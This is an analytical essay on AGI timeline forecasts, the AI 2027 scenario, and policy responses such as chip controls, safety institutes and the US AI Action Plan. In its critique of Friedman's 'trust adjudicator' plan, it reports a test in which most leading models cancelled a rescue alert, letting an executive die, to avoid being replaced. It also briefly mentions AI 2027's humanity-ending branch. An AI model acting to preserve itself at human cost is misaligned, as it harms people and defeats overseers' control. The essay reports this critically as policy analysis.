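Forecasts about AGI itself cannot be checked yet, but the same people's shorter-term forecasts can, and the expert panel has underestimated progress in several of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's median forecast that AI would score 14 percent on a test of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one set of those problems, though later sets may be harder.

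The panel's spring 2026 forecast for METR's time horizons was little more accurate. The median expert expected the best model at the end of the year to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 percent success. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The same experts expected models to reach eight-hour tasks in 2030. If the ratio METR found for earlier models held for Astra, its 80 percent horizon would already be roughly 7 to 10 hours, though METR had changed its tasks by then.

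A group with much shorter timelines made better forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts by volunteers it summed up as junior AI professionals, half of whom expected AI to surpass people at every cognitive task by 2030. Their median forecasts for AI research benchmarks were mostly accurate. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the group underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

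That record deserves some weight, but one year of benchmark scores is little help in predicting when the benchmarks will stop mattering and AGI will begin. The volunteers were also self-selected, and three-quarters of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10 percent. People who are that worried about AI are more likely than most to fill in a long survey about it.

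Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and build a track record, predicted a date between those given by these groups. In the winter before the columns, they gave about a one in four chance of a general AI system by 2027 and even odds by about 2031. Their question required the system to have some physical skill, including the ability to assemble a model car from instructions, so it was stricter in that respect than Buchanan's definition.

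### AI 2027

On 3 April 2025, nine days after Friedman's column, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, the scenario that Jake Sullivan later passed around. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. In March 2027 the company has an AI that codes better than its best engineers, and by the end of the year it has superintelligence. The story then splits into two endings, one in which AI wipes out humanity and one in which people slow down and keep control.

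The authors derived the first date in two ways. One began with METR's time horizons and extended them to the length of project that a superhuman coder would have to manage. In one version of the calculation, each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5, then 4.05, and so on, and the whole infinite series adds up to

5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

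At that point the horizon is infinite, however short it was at the start. This is less absurd than it looks, because somebody who can manage a two-year project can probably manage a four-year one. But the forecast then depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, and the data from early 2025 were barely enough to distinguish that shape from ordinary exponential growth.

The other method started with an estimate of when models would master a set of AI research tasks, then added time for each difference between those tasks and real work, such as larger codebases and slower feedback. The authors relied largely on their own judgment for these additions and for the estimates behind the rest of the story, in which AI coders speed up research and each generation builds a better one within months.

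AI 2027 described 2027 as roughly the most likely single year for AGI, but that year was never its authors' median. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 at publication, and by November 2025 he had moved it to about 2030. In spring 2026, after models had improved faster than they expected, he and his co-author Eli Lifland moved their estimates for fully automated coding back earlier by more than a year. Honest forecasters revise in both directions, but a government that had planned around these forecasts would have had to change its plans twice in a year.

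A scenario is also weaker evidence than a forecast, even when the same people write both. If a scenario needs ten things to happen in turn, and each has an 80 percent chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole scenario has about an 11 percent chance. Adding detail therefore makes a scenario less probable, even though it makes it more convincing. Forecasts of many separate events can be checked, because about 30 percent of the events given a 30 percent chance should happen, but nobody can score a scenario as a whole this way. *AI 2027* is most useful for showing what its assumptions would imply, and its separate numerical predictions are better evidence about timing than its plot.

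### The columns' window

None of the groups put even odds as early as Klein's window, which closes in March 2028, or Mundie's deadline of January 2029.

| Who forecast, and when | What they forecast | Even odds | Another point on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines able to do every occupation | 2116 | 10% by 2037 |
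| Metaculus users, winter 2024–25 | A general AI system with some physical skill | About 2031 | About 25% by 2027 |
| Volunteers forecasting 2025 | AI better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 | 90% by 2040 |
| AI experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | 25% by 2039, on the same condition |

Klein's date was therefore possible but earlier than usually expected, even among people who took short timelines seriously. The researchers gave about a 10 percent chance that AI would be able to do every task within his "two to three years". Metaculus users' forecasts were closer to his, but they still didn't consider his date likely. All these forecasts used definitions stricter in some way than Buchanan's, so using his would have made the dates slightly earlier. None of the definitions is as strict as Friedman's, so Mundie's deadline is further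 from the forecasts than Klein's.

Researchers and panellists both underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics and programming, which is a reason to move their forecast dates even earlier. How much earlier is hard to say, because training has worked better in those two fields than in any others.

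## What the columns asked governments to do

Towards the end of their interview, Klein told Buchanan that he found the policy conversation about AI frustrating. People would start by saying how close and how important the technology was, but when anybody asked what to do about it, the answers got "a little hazy". As Klein understood it, the Biden administration had done very little to hold AI back and had asked companies only to share safety data. He wondered whether the debate was about anything more than tone. The one concrete policy he could think of was the chip export controls, the US rules that limit sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China.

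Buchanan replied that officials need to understand what they are doing, and why, before they act. He made an exception for chip controls, which he called "a robustly good thing that we could do early" to buy time. He also pointed to the AI Safety Institute, which the administration had set up to test advanced models, as a way to prepare the next team to manage the technology. He thought that team should decide how strictly to regulate AI as the technology arrived.

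Marcus and Klein interpreted Buchanan's call for humility differently. Klein thought Buchanan was mainly unsure about policy. That interpretation is more awkward for the columns because it means an official who had spent four years on AI policy still had no plan to offer for 2027.

Buchanan has a decent defence. Nobody can write sensible rules for a system before knowing what it can do, but a government can hire people who will be able to write them quickly. If AGI is two years away, though, those people may only just have learned their jobs when it arrives. Buchanan seems to have expected a little more time than Klein did. Lee (2025) wrote in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* that Buchanan thought transformative AI would probably come before the end of the decade.

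Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist who used to work for Klein, published that article on 14 March, the same day as Roose's column. He wrote that lots of people wanted policymakers to take AGI seriously, and asked what that meant. His headline is a little unfair, because the writers did name some measures, but it fits the largest problems better. Friedman, for example, feared that millions of people would lose their jobs at the same time, but asked only for "a lot of planning".

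### The writers' requests

Besides chip controls, Buchanan wanted better security and safety standards. He told Klein that security around AI was too loose at San Francisco house parties. Security matters for chip policy too, because a rival that steals a finished model doesn't need the chips to train one.

Buchanan's example for safety standards was the early American railways, which he described at more length on the podcast Practical AI in early 2026. Private companies built the railways with huge investments and utopian promises, and thousands of people died in the early years. Tracks came in different widths, many trains had no air brakes, and badly coupled carriages came apart. Over several decades, the companies and the government worked out time zones, standard track, better brakes and couplings, and a safety law. Trains became both safer and faster, so Buchanan does not think safety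 and speed are in tension.

The comparison supports him on that point but doesn't fit Klein's timetable well. Railway standards came after the deaths and took decades. If AGI is three years away, regulators would have to write rules without most of the kinds of accidents from which railway regulators learned what to require. Buchanan also said on the same podcast that he tries to resist analogies in almost every context.

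Klein gave his own answer three days after the interview appeared, in Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda* (2025). The economist Tyler Cowen asked him what the federal government should do to prepare for AGI, and suggested that it start by laying people off. Klein replied that the government first had to decide what it wanted AI to do, one field at a time. In drug development, for example, he thought AI tools would propose many more molecules worth testing within five to ten years, and there would then be too few laboratory animals and human volunteers to test them on. He therefore wanted the government to make trials much easier to run. He also wanted civil service managers to have more power to hire, fire and reorganise.

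Cowen pointed out that Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator, had eight employees when it was most innovative, and argued that parts of the government could also run with a few people directing AIs. Klein agreed in theory, but he expected AI to create work in some agencies while removing it in others, and he wanted to see the systems working before anyone was fired to make room for them. He did not accept the DOGE cuts as preparation for AGI.

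These proposals are more specific than anything in Klein's question to Buchanan, but most of them were not new. Klein said he already thought the civil service rules were archaic, and removing bottlenecks was a theme of the book he was promoting. Buchanan had been arguing for a policy based on computing power since 2020. Marcus wanted more research into the kind of AI he had long advocated. It is a little suspicious that each of them said AGI required what he already favoured, but a measure that people wanted for other reasons is less likely to be a waste if AGI never comes.

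Friedman asked governments for the most. In his March column, which the Oman Observer reprinted, he wanted the United States and China to agree on rules that would give AI systems "some kind of moral reasoning" and built-in limits on their use, to prevent criminals from misusing them and the systems from going rogue. He compared this to US-Soviet nuclear arms control. He argued that without an agreement, neither country would trust a car, a watch or a toaster from the other, because these products would all contain AI, and trade would shrink to soybeans for soy sauce.

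By September Friedman had a design, largely from Craig Mundie. Every AI system would contain a "trust adjudicator" that checked each action before the system carried it out. The adjudicator would apply local laws, such as those against theft and fraud, and where no law covered the case, widely shared moral beliefs, such as honesty and respect for human life. Mundie and his colleagues had trained a language model on 200 fables from two countries to give it rudimentary moral reasoning, and he told Friedman that this small experiment showed promise. Three working groups would negotiate the technical, legal and diplomatic parts of the agreement. Any other country that wanted to trade with the group or connect to its systems would have to comply.

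Friedman conceded that the plan might be impossible, and its problems go beyond politics:

- The referee is itself an AI, since Mundie's first principle is that only AI can regulate AI. Friedman described a test in which more than half of the leading models cancelled a rescue alert, leaving an executive to die, after learning that he planned to replace them. Developers who cannot make a model behave would have to explain how they could make its referee behave.
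- China and the United States both forbid theft, but China also forbids a lot of political speech that American law protects. A referee that applies local law would have to enforce that censorship in China, including in American products.
- A few governments owned all the nuclear weapons. Friedman pointed out that private companies around the world make AI, and that open models put it in anyone's hands. Somebody who can download a model and modify it may also be able to remove the referee.

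His plan also fits poorly with Buchanan's. Buchanan feared that two countries in a race would cut corners, and wanted the democracies to build a large enough lead over China that they could give up some of it for safety. Friedman's plan required China to trust the United States while the United States withheld chips from it. The two approaches can coexist up to a point. Buchanan told Practical AI that American officials had held quiet talks with the Chinese in Geneva, but Friedman wanted the two countries to go much further and put jointly designed software inside every product.

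### How likely does AGI have to be?

Roose's column, which the AI Now Institute cites by its headline, "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready", made an argument for preparation that doesn't depend on any particular measure. He thought that preparing too much would be a smaller mistake than preparing too little. Whether he was right depends on what the preparation costs, which a simple rule makes clear. A government should act when

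B + p × L > C

C is the cost of the measure and B is its benefit if AGI doesn't come. L is the extra loss it would prevent if AGI does come, and p is the probability that AGI comes while the measure is in force. Rearranging the rule gives the lowest probability that justifies acting:

p > (C − B) / L

If B is larger than C, the measure is worth having even if AGI never arrives. Otherwise, whether it is worth having depends on p. The following two examples use invented figures.

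One cheap measure is to make AI labs protect their models against theft. Suppose this costs $1 billion and prevents $0.6 billion of ordinary hacking losses, plus a further $10 billion loss if AGI comes. To justify the remaining $0.4 billion, the probability of AGI has to be above 0.4 / 10, or 4 percent, so a 5 percent chance is enough.

A costly measure would be for the government to halt all large training runs for a year. If this costs $100 billion in delayed products and research and prevents $20 billion of ordinary harm, the net cost is $80 billion. If the halt would also prevent a $400 billion loss in the case where AGI would otherwise have come, it is worthwhile only when the probability of that case is above 80 / 400, or 20 percent.

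| Chance of AGI | Expected benefit of the cheap measure (cost: $1 billion) | Expected benefit of the costly measure (cost: $100 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.7 billion: don't act | $24 billion: don't act |
| 5% | $1.1 billion: act | $40 billion: don't act |
| 10% | $1.6 billion: act | $60 billion: don't act |
| 25% | $3.1 billion: act | $120 billion: act |

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave about a 10 percent chance of very general AI by 2027, and Metaculus users later gave about 25 percent, though each group used its own definition. Both groups should want the modest measure. Marcus could support it too, since he once said that even a 5 percent chance he was wrong was a reason to start at once. The groups should disagree about the halt, which makes sense at 25 percent but not at 10. Roose's argument therefore supports modest measures, but it can't justify drastic ones until somebody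 settles the dispute about timing.

The rule also compares acting now only with never acting, but a government can often wait and decide next year, when it will know more. Waiting makes sense if the measure is quick to introduce and AGI is unlikely to come in the meantime. It makes much less sense for a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this sort of calculation altogether in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no similar events to count and no precise model, so their numbers are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. If p could be anything from 0.3 to 30 percent, the rule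 forbids the halt at the low end of that range and requires it at the high end.

They doubt the other numbers as well. A restriction on AI might make a catastrophe more likely, in which case L is negative. They also think a government that limits people's freedom needs a justification those people could reasonably accept, and that a disputed forecast doesn't meet that standard.

This is a strong argument against basing a halt on somebody's estimate of p. It is weaker against the cheap measure, where the government can waste at most $0.4 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend "no regret" policies, which help whatever happens with AI. Under the rule, these are the measures for which B is at least as large as C.

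### Chip controls and DeepSeek

Buchanan thinks chip controls pass this test, but Marcus disagrees. In his reply to Klein, he wrote that the policies discussed in the interview, including chip controls and investment in massive infrastructure, "rest almost entirely on the assumption that AGI is nigh" and will come from language models. He warned that if language models don't lead to AGI, the United States could waste resources and get locked into battles over the wrong technology.

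Marcus was disappointed that the interview had almost nothing about research. He wanted the government to hedge by funding research on other methods, such as neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. On the day he read about promising Chinese work in that field, the Trump administration was dismantling American research institutions. He also asked what a lead in AI would be worth. A six-month lead might become permanent if it produced an unbeatable weapon, or it might add a little to economic growth. He expected rivals to keep copying almost anything anyone did with language models.

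Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the chip controls made sense with or without AGI. He said that when the Biden administration justified them, it cited nuclear weapons and code-breaking before it mentioned very powerful AI. Marcus's "almost entirely" therefore goes too far. But it seems unlikely that code-breaking alone would have led the government to cut China off from a whole class of chips, a step that Buchanan himself said it should not take lightly. The controls rest on a belief that AI will matter a great deal to military and economic power, and much less on AGI arriving by a particular date.

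Buchanan's answer doesn't cover the infrastructure, since the value of a vast data centre depends heavily on whether bigger and better language models will find enough use. Events since March 2025 have favoured him over Marcus on that question, because language models have improved much more than Marcus expected and so look less like the wrong technology. But research into other methods is cheap compared with data centres, and it would be worth funding even if the chance of needing it were small.

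The controls can work only because so few companies make advanced chips. Buchanan told Practical AI that about 97 percent of these chips come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC. TSMC relies on machines from ASML in the Netherlands and from firms in the United States and Japan, so a few friendly governments can restrict the supply.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 at what looked like a fraction of the cost. Many people took this as proof that the export controls had failed, because DeepSeek had nearly caught up without free access to the best chips. The shortage might even have pushed its engineers to use their computing power more efficiently. R1's release also fitted Marcus's expectation that leads in AI would not last.

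Buchanan took DeepSeek as evidence for the controls. He called its engineers very talented but said they had trained their models on smuggled or stockpiled American chips. With more chips, he concluded, they would be "really good". DeepSeek's chief executive said in 2024 that he had enough money and talent but not enough computing power. The company's December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model acknowledged the same limit.

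He is right that DeepSeek did not show that computing power is unimportant. R1 was also an early test of the controls, because a company can keep using stockpiled chips for a while after a ban begins. Smuggling shows that Chinese companies badly want the chips, but also that the controls don't keep all of them out. Even if the controls slow China down, they may not give Washington the time Buchanan wanted.

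Buchanan spoke frankly to ChinaTalk about the weaknesses of the controls. The host, Jordan Schneider, pointed out that exports of chip-making equipment to China had doubled after the controls began, and that the rules might cover one Chinese factory but not the one across the street. Buchanan said he would have liked the government to act faster and more aggressively, including on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. He thought the best objection was that the government couldn't enforce the rules, though he never heard anyone raise it at the time. He didn't accept that objection, but he agreed that the office responsible was chronically short of money.

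Buchanan also said that the controls only buy time, and that a country that fails to use the time gets "zero points". Klein's complaint applies here too, because nobody has written a plan for that time. One use Buchanan had in mind was getting the newest models into the work of the military and the intelligence agencies. He feared a repeat of what happened with the tank, which the British and French invented in the First World War and the Germans learned to use in the Second.

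Narayanan and Kapoor oppose export controls and other forms of what they call nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge needed to build models is already widespread and that training gets cheaper as methods and hardware improve, so enforcement would have to become increasingly draconian. This argument works better against licences and bans on open models than against chip controls, since a chip factory, unlike an open model, can't be downloaded. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that concentrating AI in a few companies is dangerous, because if thousands of products depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through Microsoft Windows.

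### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals follow from their belief that AI will change the economy over decades. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that people will remain in control of it and that it will spread in roughly the way electricity and the internet did. They count those as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't mean that AI is unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, people and firms begin to use them, and eventually whole industries reorganise around them. The columns were mostly about the first stage. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the benefits and harms come mostly from the later stages, and that each of these has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Their argument that the effects will be slow would therefore hold even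 if researchers invented new methods arbitrarily fast.

One limit is safety. The two researchers had earlier collected about 50 uses of software to predict people's behavior or what will happen to them, such as whether somebody will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistics, partly because complicated models fail in ways that are hard to foresee. A tool from the health software company Epic seemed very good at predicting sepsis when the company tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in the test data it was partly picking out patients whose doctors already suspected the condition.

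Learning by doing is also slow when mistakes are serious. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but they took more than two decades because they could not learn by crashing over and over. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan agreed that AI systems could learn to handle unusual cases without engineers writing code for each one. But much of this learning has to happen on the job inside real organisations, which takes time. A lot of a company's knowledge also isn't written down, so models can't read it.

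Then people have to change how they work. A widely reported study found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Most of them used it rarely, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little. The large gains came only after owners redesigned their buildings around the production line and retrained their workers.

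If change will be this slow, a government has time to learn from experience, and its best policy is to make society resilient, meaning better able to absorb shocks. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest protecting the free press and fair labour markets, hiring technical experts into government, requiring AI companies to report accidents, protecting whistleblowers, and helping defenders to adopt AI. They think people who disagree about the future of AI could agree on all of these. They are more cautious in favouring competition and open models, which they admit could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever appeared.

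This is the most complete policy programme anyone in the debate offered, and it answers Lee's complaint better than the columns do. It is also reassuring about ordinary jobs, where the transition seems likely to be slow and uneven. The account of slow adoption is much less reassuring about misuse, because, as Friedman wrote, bad guys "are always early adopters". A criminal can start using a new tool immediately, while a hospital has to test it, train its staff and satisfy regulators first.

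Hacking is the clearest case. Buchanan told Practical AI that Anthropic, which he advises, had used a model to find about 500 serious flaws in widely used open-source software. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such automated searches to favour defenders, who can find and repair flaws before anyone attacks. Buchanan is cautiously optimistic too, but he told ChinaTalk to expect a substantial transition period first, because many organisations don't follow even basic security advice. Slow adoption adds to the danger, because the organisations that are slow to use AI are also the ones that need it for defence.

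### Dean Ball's case for waiting

Dean Ball, who was the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, put the chance of some form of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent, but he opposed most proposals for regulating AI as premature. He discussed his reasons with the podcaster Robert Wiblin in September 2025.

Ball worries most that early rules are hard to undo. His example is laws that apply to any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Such a threshold may soon measure the wrong thing, but by then companies and agencies will have organised themselves around it. He would rather governments regulate companies according to their research spending and supervise them roughly as they supervise banks.

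Nobody knows yet how the technology will work, either. Future models might learn on the job by keeping very long notes or by changing their own internal settings, and Ball thinks these would need completely different rules. Open models might be the best protection against AI companies that have grown too powerful. If so, a law that discouraged open models would make the outcome it was meant to prevent more likely. He also expects therapists, screenwriters and teachers' unions to use a central AI regulator to protect their jobs, which would do nothing about catastrophic risks. Since AGI may change government, he sees little point in building more institutions of the existing kind.

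Under the simple rule, Ball is arguing that C is larger than it looks, because the harm from a bad law includes the better laws it prevents. That harm is real, and advocates of regulation often leave it out. But doing nothing also has lasting effects, as Friedman argued about Facebook and Twitter. Governments left the social networks alone in the 2000s, and he thinks they "took the wrong fork". By the time the harms were obvious, the companies were rich and billions of people depended on them. A law can also be easier to undo than an industry, because a legislature can set the law to expire.

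Ball believes that democratic governments are meant to react to problems, not anticipate them. That works when a country can survive the first problem and learn from it, as happened with the railways. He accepts that some dangers are different, and told Wiblin that governments are best suited to dealing with catastrophic risks, which markets and insurance handle badly. So he makes exceptions for threats that people already understand well, including biological weapons and attacks on computer systems, and for rules on transparency and whistleblowers, which he thinks would help in almost any future.

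One of Ball's exceptions is screening by companies that make DNA to order, which can check who their customers are and whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous virus. If they screen only orders longer than 50 units of DNA, an attacker can order pieces of 49 from several companies and join them together. Ball knows this but still wants the screening, backed by outbreak monitoring and rapid vaccine production. None of these layers has to be perfect, and all of them would also help against natural or accidental outbreaks. Narayanan and Kapoor make the opposite forecast but reach much the same conclusion, because they think restricting dangerous materials works equally well whether or not a terrorist has used AI.

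Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a team working on policy for the most advanced models, as he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. OpenAI has a large stake in how governments regulate AI, though Ball held these opinions before he took the job.

He has also changed his position in response to new evidence. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the largest AI models, but in 2025, after reasoning models had impressed him, he supported its successor, SB 53. Somebody who expects superintelligence within 20 years loses little by waiting a year for better evidence, but on Klein's timetable of two to three years, that wait uses up at least a third of the time available.

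## What the record shows about government preparation

Klein and Roose told readers that governments were not ready for AGI, but the debate never produced an agreed list of what a ready government would have. Five things are fairly easy to check:

- *Testing.* Officials can examine the most capable models before release, even if a company would rather they didn't.
- *Emergency plans.* Somebody is in charge if an AI system causes serious harm, and has rehearsed for it.
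- *Technical staff.* Agencies employ enough people who understand the models.
- *Lab security.* AI companies have to protect their models against theft.
- *Help for workers.* A programme and the money for it are ready if AI destroys many jobs at once.

None of these depends on when AGI arrives. An official who expected it in 2045 would still want most of them, because existing models could already help hackers.

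### The United States in March 2025

Biden's main AI policy was Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and it directed agencies to hire AI specialists and the Labor Department to study whether federal programmes could support workers who lost their jobs to AI. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule but never finished it, so the reporting requirement ended with the order.

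When Trump revoked the order, he left in place Biden's national security memorandum on AI, dated 24 October 2024. Under the memorandum, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Energy Department were to run classified tests of whether models could help with hacking or nuclear weapons. The government also promised in it to give AI labs intelligence about threats to their security, but set no security standard they had to meet. Buchanan, who worked on the memorandum, told ChinaTalk that its introduction called for a paradigm shift "within AI" and not just to AI. He wanted defence and intelligence officials, who tended to answer that they had been funding AI research since the 1980s, to see how different the new models were.

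The AI Safety Institute was the best evidence against the charge that the US government had done nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let it examine models before release, and late that year it tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it started with only about $10 million, its director left in February 2025, and it had no power to make companies submit a model or to block a release.

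Buchanan estimated that the Biden administration had hired "probably more than a thousand people" in 2023 and 2024 to work on AI across many agencies. By the time Klein's interview came out, the new administration was cutting the federal workforce. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, had published a playbook for emergencies in January 2025 that described how companies and officials could share information about attacks on AI systems. Companies took part voluntarily, and the playbook didn't cover cases where a developer lost control of its own model.

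Help for workers was the weakest of the five. The Labor Department had issued advice to employers, but there was no programme for people displaced by AI. Even the main federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition had stopped taking new cases in 2022.

The new administration had different priorities. At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation "would mean paralyzing one of the most promising technologies" in generations. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, later took its title from this line. On 23 January, Trump had ordered officials to write a new AI plan within 180 days, by 22 July. The White House took public suggestions for the plan until 15 March, the day after Roose's column.

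The columnists were therefore right that the United States was unprepared that month, though this was partly deliberate. Vance had thought about AI regulation and decided that too much was the bigger danger. Telling him that AI was more powerful than he realised might only have made him keener to build it.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain had gone furthest in testing. It founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a taskforce that had £100 million in funding, and tested o1 and the new Claude jointly with the American institute. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and moved its focus towards crime and national security. Like the American institute, it relied on companies' consent. The Labour government had promised in July 2024 to put requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by March 2025.

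Companies did not always keep their voluntary promises promptly. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google agreed to report publicly on what its models could do and how outsiders had helped assess their risks. According to Egan and colleagues, after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025, it took three weeks to publish a brief summary and more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation, and sixty British parliamentarians were among those who complained.

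The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, had applied since 2 February 2025. Developers of general-purpose models would have legal duties from August 2025, including testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models, but in March officials were still drafting the code of practice on how to comply. The rules for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026. The EU had stronger legal powers than Britain or the United States but hadn't begun to use most of them, and Britain had more practical experience of testing.

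Egan and colleagues treat Europe as a warning about regulation. European organisations contributed to just under a fifth of notable AI models in 2021 but only 5.2 percent in 2024. The AI Act can't explain much of that fall, because it came into force only in 2024. Egan and colleagues also blame older rules, such as the EU's data protection law, and concede that regulation alone does not determine competitiveness. Their argument is more convincing about the combined burden of many rules than about the AI Act itself.

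On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The change became law in summer 2026, before the rules were due to apply on 2 August. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. A company that uses AI in hiring will therefore not face them until near the end of Klein's window. The rules for general-purpose models, which bear more directly on AGI, had already begun to apply and were not postponed.

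### Believing in AGI and being ready for it

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who studies how people use AI, responded on X to Klein's interview. According to Marcus, Mollick complained that leaders and policymakers weren't considering AGI "a real possibility in the near future". Marcus thought this absurd. He listed Buchanan, Elon Musk, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Friedman, Roose and Newton among the people who already took the idea seriously, and added that Britain and the United States had set up research centres largely because of it. He argued that if policymakers were neglecting any possibility, it was that AGI was not imminent.

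Marcus was right that the idea had powerful supporters, but his list is weak evidence about the government. Most of the people on it were executives, journalists or campaigners, and Buchanan had left office. Musk did have influence in Washington at the time, but Marcus wrote only that he imagined David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, agreed with Musk. The research centres also had a purpose apart from AGI, since they tested whether existing models could help someone make a weapon. Marcus found it depressing that Trump had barely mentioned AI in his speech to Congress the night before, but that omission supports Mollick's case more than Marcus's.

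The AI Now Institute, by contrast, argued that talk of AGI gave governments an excuse to "sit on their hands" while existing AI affected people's lives. It also called both administrations enablers of the industry. Its history of AI policy includes a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, hoping for broad advances in machine intelligence and worried that Japan would achieve them first. The programme failed to meet its own goals.

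Mollick, Marcus and AI Now were arguing about how much attention AGI was getting, which is a separate matter from how well governments had prepared. An official who is certain that AGI will arrive in 2027 can respond only by approving more data centres, while one who thinks the whole idea is silly can still fund unemployment insurance, which would help if AGI put people out of work. The headline on Klein's interview, "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", was about belief, and it could have been completely true without anybody having a plan.

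### The Action Plan and its gaps

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a break with censorship and regulation. CAISI was to focus on demonstrable dangers, such as hacking and biological weapons, evaluate foreign models, and defend American companies against burdensome rules abroad. Much of the institute's earlier work continued. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, traces CAISI's testing process to the Biden administration and notes that it still had voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release.

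The new AI plan came out on 23 July, a day late. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists "nearly a hundred Federal actions" aimed at faster innovation, more infrastructure, and American leadership abroad. Between them, some of these actions dealt with all five parts of preparation, which was much more than Vance's speech alone had suggested. The plan recommended testing advanced models for national security risks, adding AI to the government's incident response procedures, recruiting specialists, and working with the labs to protect their technology. It also proposed a research hub at the Labor Department to track AI's effects on jobs, with retraining for people who lost theirs.

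Writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in November 2025, Egan and her two co-authors examined the gap between recommending a programme and having one that works. They judged that "the status quo is insufficient". They called the plan an ambitious foundation but a "high-level blueprint" that left open how agencies would carry it out and what legal authority they had. Most of the technical expertise was still inside a handful of companies, and the government was "playing catch-up".

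The columnists thought that relying on companies' voluntary promises would become riskier because the promises would become harder to keep. A promise to add safeguards against biological weapons requires no sacrifice while models are too weak to help make them. Once a model can help, keeping the promise may mean delaying a release while competitors go ahead. The columnists therefore wanted officials to draft a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing, to use if the voluntary arrangements failed.

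They also recommended making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and funding it properly, protecting whistleblowers, and writing contingency plans for particular disasters. They wanted officials and companies to rehearse emergencies together and to review what went wrong after each real one. The proposals are sensible and mostly cheap, which makes it more damning that the government still needed this advice eight months after the columns. None of the proposals concerned displaced workers, because the study was about national security.

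Egan and colleagues also explained why waiting for clear evidence can fail. In one survey, most virologists expected that no AI would outperform a top team at troubleshooting difficult laboratory work until after 2030. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 was beating 94 percent of experts on a test of this skill and matching the best. The test measures only advice, so the result does not show that o3 could have made a virus or caused an outbreak. But a health agency that had planned around the virologists' forecast would have been about five years late.

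The three writers did not want heavy regulation, but they argued that one serious accident could lead to it, as happened after the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which killed nobody but helped to stop approvals of new American reactors for decades. On this view, preparation protects the industry as well as the public. Vance might have accepted that argument more readily than one about AGI.

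### How Mythos changed American policy

On 4 May 2026 The New York Times published an essay by Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy for Trump, and a co-author from the other party, whom AI Law Wiki (2026) identifies as Ben Buchanan. Currier (2026) reproduced the opening in a blog post, *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren’t Doing Nearly Enough*. Ball and Buchanan wrote that "Washington lacks urgency" and that the country had no strong plan for AI's dangers. They warned that unless the country changed course, AI would overwhelm a "distracted and sclerotic" government.

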